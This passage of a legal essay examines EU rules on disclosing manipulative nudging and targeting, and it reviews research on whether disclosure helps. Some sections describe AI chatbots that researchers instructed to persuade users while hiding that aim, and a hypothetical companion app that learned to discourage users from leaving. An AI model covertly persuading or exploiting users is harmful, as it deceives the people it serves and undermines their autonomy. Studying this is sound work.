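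| Digital Services Act, Articles 25 to 27 and 38 | Online platforms, except small ones; Article 38 binds only the largest | Who is behind an advert, why this user sees it, and how the platform ranks content | Manipulative interfaces; adverts based on profiling with sensitive data | Has applied in full since February 2024 |
| Regulation 2024/900 on political advertising | Controllers that target political adverts online | The groups targeted, the data used, and the goals and logic of the targeting | Targeting without explicit consent; profiling with sensitive data | Has applied since October 2025 |
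| AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | Companies and public bodies that supply or use AI systems | Nothing | Manipulative techniques likely to cause significant harm | Has applied since February 2025 |
| AI Act, Article 50(1) and (3) | Providers of chatbots; organisations that use emotion recognition | That people are dealing with an AI system, or that a system is reading their emotions | Nothing | Has applied since August 2026 |
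| Digital Fairness Act | Traders dealing with consumers | Paid promotion by influencers; the real price of items sold for virtual currency | Manipulative interfaces; some personalised adverts and prices | Proposed in November 2026 |

### Consumer law and personalised prices

The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 bans traders from misleading consumers or putting undue pressure on them. Traders may never falsely claim that an offer is about to end, so a countdown clock that restarted every night would be illegal, but the shopping app's clock is accurate. *Regulating Dark Patterns* (2023) points out that the directive does not mention dark patterns or the exploitation of behavioural biases, so authorities have to apply its general rules to such cases.

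The European Commission tried to do this for targeting in its 2021 guidance on the directive. One of its examples of undue influence is a trader who detects that a teenager is in a vulnerable mood and sends emotional messages at that moment. Showing a countdown to impulsive customers late at night is a milder version of this. The guidance is not binding. A trader found to be using undue influence would have to stop the practice rather than explain it.

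Since 28 May 2022, consumer law has also expressly required online traders to tell consumers before they buy if the price was personalised using automated decision-making. A notice such as "Our system set this price for you" would probably be enough. The trader does not have to reveal which data it used or whether other customers pay less, and the duty does not cover prices that rise and fall with demand for everyone.

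If the shopping app used its impulse score to set each customer's discount, the company would have to disclose that the price was personalised. This duty would not apply if all customers could get the same discount and the score determined only when they saw it, even though the timing could cost an impulsive customer far more than a small difference in price would.

### The Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA) regulates online platforms, which store content for their users and make it public. These include social networks and marketplaces, but not a shop that sells only its own goods through its own app. Article 25 bans platforms from designing or running their interfaces in a way that deceives or manipulates users or otherwise impairs their ability to make free and informed decisions. The Commission applied this ban in December 2025, when it fined the social network X €120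 million, partly because anyone could buy a "verified" blue tick without X properly checking who they were.

Article 26 requires platforms to label each advert, identify on whose behalf it appears and who paid for it, and give meaningful information about the main parameters that determined who sees it. Users must be able to reach this information directly from the advert. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *European Data Protection Board guidelines map how the DSA meets the GDPR* (2025) notes that the duty also covers adverts that involve no profiling, such as one for running shoes beside an article about marathons.

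Suppose a marketplace shows a clothing brand's countdown mainly to users with high impulse scores. The score is one of the main parameters, so the marketplace should mention it in the information attached to the advert. That disclosure would be close to the notice beside the clock that the GDPR probably does not require. The duty applies even if the countdown has little effect on users. But the marketplace might describe the score vaguely, for example as "your shopping habits". Article 26 also covers only promotions that someone pays the platform to show, so it would not apply to a countdown for the marketplace's own offers.

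Article 27 may apply to those offers, because it covers any system a platform uses to rank or suggest content. The platform must state in its terms and conditions which criteria matter most and why. A marketplace that ranks offers mainly by how much it expects each user to spend would struggle to comply by saying only that the offers are "relevant to you". EU law therefore already expressly requires platforms to disclose information that can reveal the goal of personalised influence, although users have to look for it in the terms and conditions.

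Under Article 38, platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must offer a version of each recommender system that does not use profiling. In its final guidelines on the DSA and the GDPR, the EDPB says that platforms should present the options equally and not nudge users towards the version that uses profiling. While a user has the non-profiling version switched on, the platform should not continue to collect and use their data to profile them. After consulting the board of national DSA regulators, the EDPB also addressed whether the largest platforms should keep the user's choice of that version until the user actively changes it.

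As the EDPB explains, the GDPR requires companies to provide information when they collect the data, whereas the DSA requires platforms to provide it with the advert, when they may already have processed the data. A platform that complies with one duty has therefore not necessarily complied with the other.

### Who deals with a manipulative countdown?

The DSA's ban on manipulative interfaces does not apply to practices covered by the GDPR or the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive (Article 25(2)). Lawyers therefore have to decide which law covers a design before they can determine whether it is illegal.

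*The interplay between the GDPR and DSA* (2025), by the law firm Mason Hayes & Curran, summarises a two-part test that the EDPB proposed in its 2025 draft. A deceptive design falls under the GDPR if the company processes personal data and the behaviour the design influences relates to that processing. The message "There are only a few products left in stock" may fall outside the GDPR when everyone sees it. It falls under the GDPR if the company adds "Enter your email address now and make a reservation", because the message then pressures people into handing over data. In the final version, the EDPB revised this example to clarify that it concerns designs that manipulate people into providing personal data.

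The countdown at 23:30 meets the first part of the test but probably not the second. The app uses personal data to choose its target, but it pressures the customer to buy something, not to share data. Other regulators would therefore be responsible for the countdown's design. Osborne Clarke places simple scarcity messages under the DSA, but when a trader shows one to a consumer, the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive normally covers it and the DSA's ban does not apply. The ban would not cover the shopping app anyway, because the app is not a platform.

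The test determines which authority deals with a deceptive interface. The GDPR still applies to the impulse score, so the company has to account for the data it used to select the customer. The EDPB's draft also included a broader passage on addictive design, which listed countdown timers as an example. According to Osborne Clarke, the GDPR applies to such designs if they rely on personal data, generate new data or shape behaviour in contexts involving personal data. An authority could use that reasoning to examine the targeted countdown. Some respondents to the consultation doubted the scientific basis for calling certain designs addictive.

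Academics have criticised the division for different reasons. In *Feedback to the European Data Protection Board’s Guidelines 3/2025*, Santos, Bielova and colleagues (2025) object to the term "deceptive design" because many harmful interfaces, such as those that repeat a request until users give in, contain nothing false. They also argue that the DSA adequately regulates the transparency of adverts but does not address targeted manipulation through advertising. Recital 67 of the DSA supports their concern by stating that legitimate advertising practices that comply with EU law are not in themselves dark patterns.

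### Political adverts

The most detailed duty to explain targeting is in Regulation 2024/900, which has applied to political advertising since 10 October 2025. Anyone who uses personal data to target political adverts online must help each recipient understand the "logic involved" and the main parameters. They must disclose, among other things, the groups targeted, the categories of data used, the goals of the targeting, the reasons for choosing those parameters, and whether an AI system was used to target or deliver the advert.

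For example, a party may want to discourage supporters of its rival from voting. It shows adverts about long queues at polling stations to people under 25 who have rarely voted. A compliant notice would have to include something like this:

> "We chose people under 25 who seldom vote, because we think they are the most likely to stay at home if they expect to wait."

A recipient who reads this knows what the party is trying to do and why it picked them. But even here, the duty to explain covers how the party selected its audience, not how the message works psychologically, so the party doesn't have to explain why the picture of a queue is discouraging.

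The regulation also lets a controller target political adverts online only with data it collected from the person, and only if that person has explicitly consented to the use of their data for political advertising in particular. The controller cannot use sensitive data, such as religion or political opinions, to profile people. Google and Meta stopped accepting political adverts in the EU around the time the rules took effect, and Meta called the requirements unworkable. A strict disclosure duty can therefore lead companies to abandon a practice instead of disclosing it, although the consent rules and legal uncertainty probably also influenced their decision.

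### The AI Act

The AI Act bans some manipulation outright. Under Article 5(1)(a), which has applied since 2 February 2025, a practice is illegal if it meets four conditions:

1. An AI system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
2. These techniques aim to distort people's behaviour materially, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
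3. People make a decision they would not otherwise have made.
4. The decision causes significant harm to them or others, or is reasonably likely to do so.

Authorities can fine a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The ban does not depend on secrecy alone, so a company cannot make a harmful system legal just by describing it in a notice.

The fourth condition excludes most everyday nudges. In its February 2025 guidelines on the ban, the Commission counts physical, psychological and financial harm, and considers how severe and lasting the harm is and how vulnerable the victims are. If the shopping app leads typical customers to spend an extra €6 a month, the harm is very unlikely to be significant. The Commission also gives the example of a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking. Quitting is uncomfortable,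 but the ban does not apply because the chatbot is unlikely to cause significant harm. Susser and colleagues would still call this manipulation, as in their martini example.

A second ban, in Article 5(1)(b), covers AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. It has the same harm threshold. Debt could count as an economic situation, but a tendency to buy on impulse when tired does not fit the list well.

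In the guidelines, the Commission also takes the view that the ban can apply even if nobody intended the manipulation, for example because a system learned it by exploiting feedback from users. The GDPR's rules on purposes don't address this as directly. A company could argue that the word "purposefully" in the ban requires a human purpose, and the CJEU has not decided the point.

Two disclosure duties in Article 50 of the AI Act have applied since 2 August 2026. Providers must design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. Organisations that use emotion recognition must tell the people exposed to it that the system is operating. People must receive this information by their first interaction or exposure. The amendments that the Commission proposed in November 2025 did not postpone either duty.

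Neither duty requires a company to explain how it uses its advantage. Telling users of a companion app that the companion is artificial, which they already know, does not reveal that the app has learned to discourage people from leaving. The duty on emotion recognition is more relevant to manipulation, but it covers only systems that use biometric data, such as a voice, a face or a typing rhythm. Article 50 therefore requires a company to disclose that its app detects sadness from how someone types, but not that it detects sadness from what they write. Software that infers from slow typing that a shopper is tired would not trigger the duty either, because Recital 18 treats fatigue as a physical state.

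### The Digital Fairness Act proposal

On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed the *Digital Fairness Act* (DFA), a regulation that would replace the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive and apply directly in all member states. In the explanatory memorandum, the Commission describes its mandate as tackling dark patterns, addictive design and online profiling, "especially where consumer vulnerabilities are exploited for commercial purposes". Parliament and the member states have not yet taken positions on the proposal. It would start to apply 12 months after entering into force.

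Article 10 would ban any trader from running an online interface in a way that is likely to deceive or manipulate consumers or materially distort their economic behaviour. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that this resembles Article 25 of the DSA but is not limited to platforms, so it would close the gap in the DSA. The ban would cover the shopping app. It could also cover the shop that shows every visitor the same countdown, because it does not depend on personal data. A court would still have to decide whether a countdown to a real deadline manipulates consumers.

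The proposal also includes a blacklist of ten designs that would always be illegal. They include fake notifications, deliberately complicated ways to refuse, and repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision, according to *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026). The Commission could add designs to the list without a new legislative procedure.

The proposed rules on personalisation are narrower. As the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog describes them, Article 12 would ban adverts based on profiling that uses sensitive data, or that targets someone the trader knows with reasonable certainty to be a minor. Article 13 would ban personalised prices that are reasonably likely to harm minors or vulnerable consumers, again only if the trader knows about their situation. The Commission's preferred option in its impact assessment also included a ban on personalised adverts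 that exploit consumers' vulnerabilities in general. That ban would have covered the practice at the centre of the shopping app example, but Article 12 does not include it.

A company might still break the general rules by exploiting a vulnerable customer. Under Article 5(3), vulnerability could result from a "specific misfortune or circumstance of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment". *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) welcomes the recognition that vulnerability can come from personal circumstances and not only from fixed categories such as age. But Domínguez de Olazábal, a policy adviser at EDRi, complains that being vulnerable would no longer be enough. She argues that ordinary exhaustion, loneliness or money worries can change how people respond to commercial pressure. Being tired at 23:30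 seems unlikely to be grave enough, so her criticism applies to the shopping app.

Article 17 concerns addictive features, including autoplay, endless scrolling, engagement streaks and certain AI interactions. Companies would mostly have to let users switch them off. The language app from the earlier example could keep its 214-day streak if users could disable it. The Commission considered requiring such features to be off by default but rejected the idea, partly because it could disrupt business models and consumer experience. Domínguez de Olazábal compares the result to cookie banners, since users would again have to protect themselves through settings that companies have little reason to make convenient. She cites the Commission's consultation, in which 58% of respondents who supported EU action on addictive design preferred an opt-in. She also worries that a company could use the off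 switch as a defence, even if the feature was manipulative enough to break Article 10.

The express disclosure duties in the proposal mostly concern money. Influencers would have to label paid posts as an "advertisement" or "commercial collaboration", and games would have to show what an item priced in virtual coins costs in euros. The Brussels Times' *EU unveils plan to ban dark patterns and addictive digital designs* (2026) reports that the proposal would also require clearer information about event tickets whose prices change with demand. Article 10, which deals with manipulation itself, would ban the practice instead of requiring companies to explain it. The Commission could fine companies up to 6% of worldwide turnover in certain cross-border cases.

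The European consumer organisation BEUC's *EU's plan to tackle manipulative digital practices will benefit consumers* (2026) supports the proposal. Sibony and colleagues also see significant advances in it but consider its title misleading, because the regulation would also govern unfair practices in physical shops. They would let the Commission update the whole list of banned practices, including offline ones.

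### What do these laws imply about the GDPR?

Companies can use these laws to argue that the GDPR contains no duty to disclose nudging. EU legislators expressly required disclosure of personalised prices, the parameters behind adverts and the goals of political targeting, so they evidently state such duties when they want them. Regulation 2024/900 supports this argument best, because it uses the GDPR's phrase "logic involved" without the link to Article 22, and its heading describes the requirements as "additional". If the GDPR already obliged every advertiser to explain the goals and logic of its targeting, the legislators would have had little to add.

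Supporters of a duty can reply that a 2024 law is weak evidence of what legislators meant in 2016. Legislators also often restate existing duties to make them easier to enforce. According to *Regulating Dark Patterns*, the EU added an express ban to the DSA because disputes about how the older consumer rules applied had limited those rules' effect on dark patterns. Domínguez de Olazábal makes the same point about the new blacklist, which would ban designs that are often already illegal.

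The duty to disclose personalised prices shows why two laws might require similar information. Before this duty was adopted, Zuiderveen Borgesius and Poort argued that the GDPR already required shops to disclose that they used personal data to personalise prices. Their argument could still be right, because the later duty applies before each purchase rather than when the shop collects the data, and consumer authorities can enforce it. The recital on the later duty also states that the duty does not affect the GDPR. The DSA and the AI Act contain similar clauses.

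The companies' lobbying somewhat weakens their position. *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth* (Goutbeek, 2025) reports that Apple, Google, TikTok and others opposed the DFA, arguing that existing EU law already addressed the harms. A company that told the Commission this would find it harder to argue in court that the law does not cover such practices. It could answer that it meant the consumer rules, not the GDPR.

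The second argument for a GDPR duty is that the specific laws leave gaps. The shopping app is not a platform, its countdown does not cause significant harm to most customers, and it offers everyone the same price. Consumer law might ban the countdown as undue influence, but it contains no express duty to disclose the score. The European Commission's *Study on “Online advertising at the crossroads of different regulatory frameworks”* (2026) also found that filling gaps in the EU's rules could improve transparency and user control. In *Digital Fairness Act*, Albert, Sax and Helberger (2026) wanted the new law to cover the full range of unfair digital practices, partly because manipulative designs follow predictably from business models that depend on engagement.

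Some gaps would remain even if the DFA became law. Suppose an employer analyses staff records to find people who rarely refuse requests and asks them to work overtime late on Friday, when they are tired. The employees are not consumers, the company's internal messages are not a public platform, and the harm may be too small for the AI Act. The GDPR still applies, because the employer is using personal data to choose whom to pressure and when.

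A gap in these laws alone does not prove that the GDPR fills it, since legislators may have chosen not to require disclosure of some influence. The argument from express duties is therefore strong against a general obligation to explain persuasion techniques, which even the political advertising rules do not impose, but much weaker against duties the GDPR already contains. An employer or shop still has to state its purposes accurately and treat people fairly, whatever later laws require of platforms and political parties.

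If Parliament used the DFA negotiations to add a duty to tell consumers that a company targets their weaknesses, companies the duty didn't cover would probably cite it as proof that the GDPR had never required such disclosure. Legislators could prevent that by stating in the text that the new duty only makes an existing one more specific.

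## Does telling people about manipulation protect them?

A duty to disclose nudging, whether courts find it in the GDPR or legislators write a new one, would help customers directly only if they read the disclosure, the disclosure was accurate, and knowing about the influence helped them resist it. Researchers have mostly tested these conditions separately, with more encouraging results for some than for others.

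### Do people read and understand notices?

Most people skip privacy notices. In *The Biggest Lie on the Internet* (2020), Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch asked 543 students to join a fictitious social network. About three quarters joined without opening the privacy policy, and the others spent an average of 73 seconds on it. In *Please understand we cannot provide further information* (2022), Wulf and Seizov cite an analysis of click data in which 48,000 online shoppers spent negligible time on pages of legal information.

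Many people do want to know about automated decisions. Wulf and Seizov surveyed 835 British adults, and 65% opposed letting businesses make automated decisions about them without telling them. When asked how much they wanted to know, 59% chose an explanation that covered at least the system's basic logic and the personal data involved. However, 90% had never asked a company how it used their data. Most of those who hadn't asked had not felt the need, and 13% of all respondents did not know they had the right. The respondents were fairly young and well educated, so awareness among the general public may be lower.

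A short message at the moment of choice might work better for people who want to be told but will not go looking, though many still do not take in what it says. Michaelsen (2024), in *Transparency and nudging*, reviewed experiments in which researchers placed a brief disclosure next to a nudge. In several of them, about half the participants or fewer could correctly answer simple multiple-choice questions about what the disclosure had told them. In two other studies, about a third of participants noticed unaided that the researchers had preselected an option, and the share rose to almost 60% when a message pointed this out.

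### Are companies' explanations accurate and complete?

Wulf, Seizov and their colleagues also used their own right of access to ask 100 companies and public bodies they already dealt with, including airlines, banks and online shops, about automated processing of their data. The final answer took 23 days on average and 112 days at the slowest. The average answer was about 2,400 words long, including the privacy policy it usually referred to, and a German online newspaper's exceeded 19,000. Almost a third of the organisations only copied their privacy policy or pointed to it.

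The researchers judged 57 of the 100 answers clear and informative enough to satisfy the GDPR. Only 18 met the higher standard of a full explanation, which had to cover the extent and type of automated processing, its logic and its consequences for the consumer. Another 45 left out part of the explanation, 31 organisations said they made no automated decisions, and six answers were too opaque to classify.

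The meal-kit company HelloFresh gave one of the clearer answers. It said that it profiled customers to send them offers "interesting and relevant to their needs", using data such as how many boxes they had received and whether they had paused their orders. Wulf and Seizov praised the plain language. A customer who reads the answer learns which behaviour the company watches, but not why a pause in orders matters. HelloFresh may want to win back customers who are losing interest, but the company did not mention that goal in its answer.

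Wulf and Seizov could not inspect the companies' systems, so they could not directly measure how accurate the answers were, but comparing similar businesses suggests that many were incomplete. British Airways and Delta reported no automated processing, EasyJet mentioned only cookies, Finnair said it sorted customers into segments, and Ryanair described an algorithm for assigning seats. Yet all of their websites used cookies, and the airlines sell much the same product in much the same way. When Wulf and Seizov found similar gaps among insurers, they blamed the lack of a common standard more than deliberate concealment. Their sample was not representative, and they collected the answers years before *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* clarified what an explanation must contain.

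Researchers can check explanations of adverts more directly by buying adverts themselves. For a 2018 study, Athanasios Andreou and colleagues did this on Facebook and compared the targeting they had chosen with the "Why am I seeing this?" messages that users received. The messages were often incomplete and sometimes misleading. When an advertiser combined several characteristics, Facebook tended to reveal only the most common one. If an advertiser targeted impulsive people who owned a smartphone, users could receive a true but almost useless explanation that mentioned only the smartphone. Facebook has since changed its explanations, and the Digital Services Act now requires platforms to give the main targeting parameters. The study therefore may not reflect what users see today, but it still shows how an explanation can mislead.

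Users were dissatisfied with how platforms explained their recommendations before that law. Ruohonen (2023), in *Mysterious and Manipulative Black Boxes*, analysed answers to the European Commission's 2020 consultation on it. Among those whose answers he could classify, 583 said they could not get enough information about why a platform recommended something to them, and 58 said the information was partly or fully sufficient. People with complaints are more likely to answer a consultation, so these figures do not show how common the view was among all users.

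### Does disclosing a nudge weaken it?

Most experiments suggest that nudges still work when people are told about them, so a duty to disclose them may not protect people. These experiments followed a 2009 argument by the philosopher Luc Bovens that nudges "work best in the dark", which would mean that disclosure makes them less effective.

Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues (2015), in *Warning*, asked American volunteers to complete a hypothetical form about end-of-life medical care. (The paper reports 758 participants in one place and 1,027 in another.) Some volunteers received a form with the options that favoured comfort already ticked, while others received one with the options that prolonged life already ticked. Half of each group learned about the pre-ticked options before they began, and the rest only afterwards.

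| | Chose comfort when the form favoured comfort | Chose comfort when the form favoured longer life | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not warned in advance | 46.9% | 30.2% | 17 points |
| Warned in advance | 50.7% | 41.2% | 10 points |

These are averages across five treatments, such as dialysis and feeding tubes. The researchers stressed that the preselected answers still affected people who knew about them. But the gap was about two fifths smaller among people who were warned, although the researchers concluded only that the warning may have weakened the effect.

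*Can Nudges Be Transparent and Yet Effective?* (Bruns, Kantorowicz-Reznichenko and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment on disclosing a default. In the working-paper version, 214 students in Rotterdam each received €10 and could give part of it to a climate fund. Most saw a button that suggested €8. Some also read that this default "might have an influence on your decision", some that its purpose was to encourage higher contributions, and some both. The default raised contributions even when students knew its purpose, but the result was less clear for those who read only that it might influence them. Each of the five groups had about 43 students, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect of disclosure.

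Pooling many studies reduces that problem. Bruns, Fillon and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing transparent and covert nudges*, combined 117 results from 23 publications with 15,855 participants. Disclosed nudges changed behaviour slightly more than covert ones, by 0.12 standard deviations. But two methods of correcting for unpublished results reduced this advantage to about zero, while a third increased it to 0.40. The advantage also disappeared when the researchers looked only at studies that included a group without any nudge. The safest reading is that disclosure did not noticeably weaken the nudges in these studies.

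Disclosure does sometimes weaken a nudge. Michaelsen cites an experiment on giving part of a 50-cent bonus to charity, in which disclosing the default reduced the share of donors from 62% to 50%. Disclosure also weakened a nudge that encouraged people to choose a risky lottery because others had. But Paunov, Vogel and colleagues (2022), in *Transparent by choice*, found that disclosing digital defaults in advance made people more likely to go along with them.

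This research does not show that customers would accept a company's targeting if they knew about it, although a company could cite it to argue that they would. Defaults account for 88% of the results in the meta-analysis, and only two of the 23 publications involved field interventions with real consequences. Many of the experiments nudged people towards something most of them approve of, such as giving to charity, or towards helping the researchers by answering extra questions. One disclosure told participants that complying would "guarantee" that the team could achieve its research objectives, which is closer to a request than a warning. Many participants also came from online panels, where researchers decide whether to approve their work and pay them. Michaelsen suspects that people's reactions will depend on whether the nudge fits their own values. A countdown that exploits someone's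 poor self-control fits those values much less well than a suggested donation does.

### Does a label or warning weaken persuasion by AI?

Whether disclosure protects people depends on what they learn from it. Telling them that a message comes from an AI system makes little difference. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written argument for one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The argument moved their support by an average of 9.74 points out of 100. Labeling it as AI-written did not significantly change this effect, though most people who saw the label believed it. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, found that such labels made content seem less accurate but otherwise had limited effects.

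*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) compared a label of this kind with a disclosure of the chatbot's aim. In the last week of July 2026, just before the AI Act's duty to identify chatbots took effect, 1,500 British adults talked to a chatbot that argued for a policy. One group saw no label, another saw a prominent notice that the content was AI-generated, and a third saw the same notice along with the chatbot's actual instructions, including the side it was to take and the direction to hide its aim to persuade.

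Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points without a label, by 13.1 points with the AI notice and by 6.3 points when people read the instructions, which revealed the chatbot's aim. Few people could have learned anything from the notice, since at least 98% of every group realised they were talking to a chatbot. People who read the instructions argued back more and rated the conversation as more manipulative.

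A more general warning may be enough. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, ran two experiments with 3,208 Americans, who talked about politics with a chatbot instructed to change their minds. Some first read that language models can be "prompted" to persuade or manipulate and may present information selectively. Across both experiments, warnings reduced the change in people's views by 48%. In the second experiment, also telling some participants which side the chatbot would take made no significant difference. The warnings did not significantly reduce trust in AI in general.

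Both teams found that people resist persuasion better when they are thinking about it, and neither needed to explain any psychology. This suggests that, in the model notices for the shopping app, a sentence about the company's goal could help customers more than a description of how countdowns work.

Shopping may differ from politics, however. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, had 2,012 regular readers choose an e-book from a large catalogue. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. The detection score in the table is the share of the books a participant named as promoted that were actually sponsored. Participants who noticed no bias scored zero.

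| How participants found books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine that ranked sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that put sponsored books first but described them neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade and conceal it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

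The warning and labels lowered the share of participants who chose a sponsored book by 5.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Judging by the published margins of error, the true reduction could be as large as about 12 points, but even then about half of the participants would have picked a sponsored book.

Participants could then keep their book or exchange it for a dollar. The researchers next revealed which books they had promoted and offered the same choice again. In the three groups with a persuasive chatbot, the share who kept their book fell by only about five points. Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign that the chatbot had created real conviction. It may also show that a sponsored book was a good choice for most people and that the stakes were too small to make them angry. Someone who had bought €200 headphones they could not afford might react differently.

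No experiment has directly tested why warnings helped so much more in the political studies. One possible reason is that the shoppers learned that the chatbot would promote certain books, whereas Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's participants could read their chatbot's instructions. People may also be used to ignoring the word "Sponsored", or may not mind buying something a seller recommends.

None of these disclosures told people that a company was using their own data against them. The closest test is a 2021 study of targeted adverts by Philipp Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues, with 828 participants in two experiments. The adverts were aimed at either introverts or extraverts. People who filled in a short questionnaire about their own extraversion were up to 26 percentage points more accurate at recognising the adverts aimed at them. Reading a description of extraversion did not help. If this holds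 for other traits, a customer would learn more from seeing their own impulsiveness score than from reading that the company estimates one. However, the study did not measure whether people resisted the targeting.

### How much of this would carry over to a real service?

The biggest difference is that participants in the chatbot experiments were shown the disclosure directly, while customers mostly skip notices. Suppose the timed countdown makes impulsive customers spend an extra €6 a month, and a warning would halve this for anyone who read it, as it did in the political experiments. If the warning appeared beside the countdown and everyone read it, the extra spending would fall to €3. If it appeared only in the privacy notice, where the GDPR's clearest duties apply, and one customer in twenty read it, the average would fall to €5.85.

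People would also see real warnings many times. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr note that the effect may weaken with repetition, as it plausibly would for a customer seeing their fortieth countdown. They wrote their disclosure to be noticed, whereas a company would have a commercial reason to test different wordings and keep the one that lost the fewest sales.

The experiments could also underestimate the benefit. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr required people to exchange at least two rounds of messages with the chatbot, but a real user could read the disclosure and close the window. A customer who learned about the impulse score might delete the app, switch off its notifications or object to direct marketing. Studies that measure only how people respond to the next message miss these reactions, which might matter most for a customer with a serious spending problem.

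### Is disclosure the wrong remedy?

In *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014), the legal scholars Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argued that laws requiring disclosure usually fail because people lack the time and expertise to use the information. Research on privacy notices gives their argument considerable support. The nudge experiments point to another problem, that people may understand a disclosure and still do what the nudge encourages.

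If disclosure doesn't change how much people spend, whether it has failed depends on what the duty to disclose is for. On Susser and colleagues' account, people who understand an influence and go along with it are not being manipulated, so disclosure would still have respected their autonomy. This defence holds only if people understood the influence, which most nudge studies did not confirm. It also offers little to compulsive buyers, who may know exactly how a countdown timer is influencing them and buy anyway.

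Critics therefore prefer rules about conduct. The e-book experiment allows a rough comparison of the two approaches. When the persuasive chatbot's promotions were labelled, 55.5% of people chose a sponsored book, compared with 26.8% when the chatbot described the books neutrally, as a ban on covert sales talk might require. Lawmakers could also require companies to keep targeting based on personal weaknesses switched off until a customer turns it on. This default would protect people who never read disclosures, but companies would have good reason to nudge them into changing it.

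The best reply is that a few lawyers, journalists or researchers can use a disclosure on behalf of millions of people who ignore it. The French Uber drivers had this kind of help with their data requests. Wulf and Seizov describe other drivers who went to court in Amsterdam. In March 2021, the district court ordered the ride-hailing company Ola to explain an algorithm that fined drivers for invalid rides, but refused similar requests about Uber's systems. In 2023, the appeal court largely sided with the drivers, including in the Uber cases.

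Regulators can demand information from a company directly, so they need public disclosures about manipulation less than is sometimes suggested. A public statement mainly helps them decide whom to investigate and gives them something to compare with the company's internal documents. Outsiders can't demand information this way, so they depend more on what companies publish. The Digital Services Act partly addresses this by requiring the largest platforms to keep a public archive of adverts and give researchers access to data. The European Commission's fine against X in December 2025 covered failures to meet both requirements.

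Disclosure can also deter a company from using a practice, because people may object once they know about it. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, people who had read the chatbot's instructions considered the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties against it. Wulf and Seizov cite research in which consumers reacted very negatively to a clear explanation of personalised pricing. A shop that had to publish the sentence about impulse buying might decide to stop calculating the score. But the prospect of such a reaction also gives the shop a strong reason to describe the score vaguely. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr point out that a disclosure of purpose is only as reliable as the company that writes it, and conclude that such disclosures should be binding and open to audit.

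The law would have to require different disclosures for different readers. A customer using an app at 23:30 can use one short sentence about what the app is designed to get them to do. A researcher or a claimant's lawyer needs to know which data the company used, what the system was optimising for and what the company's own tests found.
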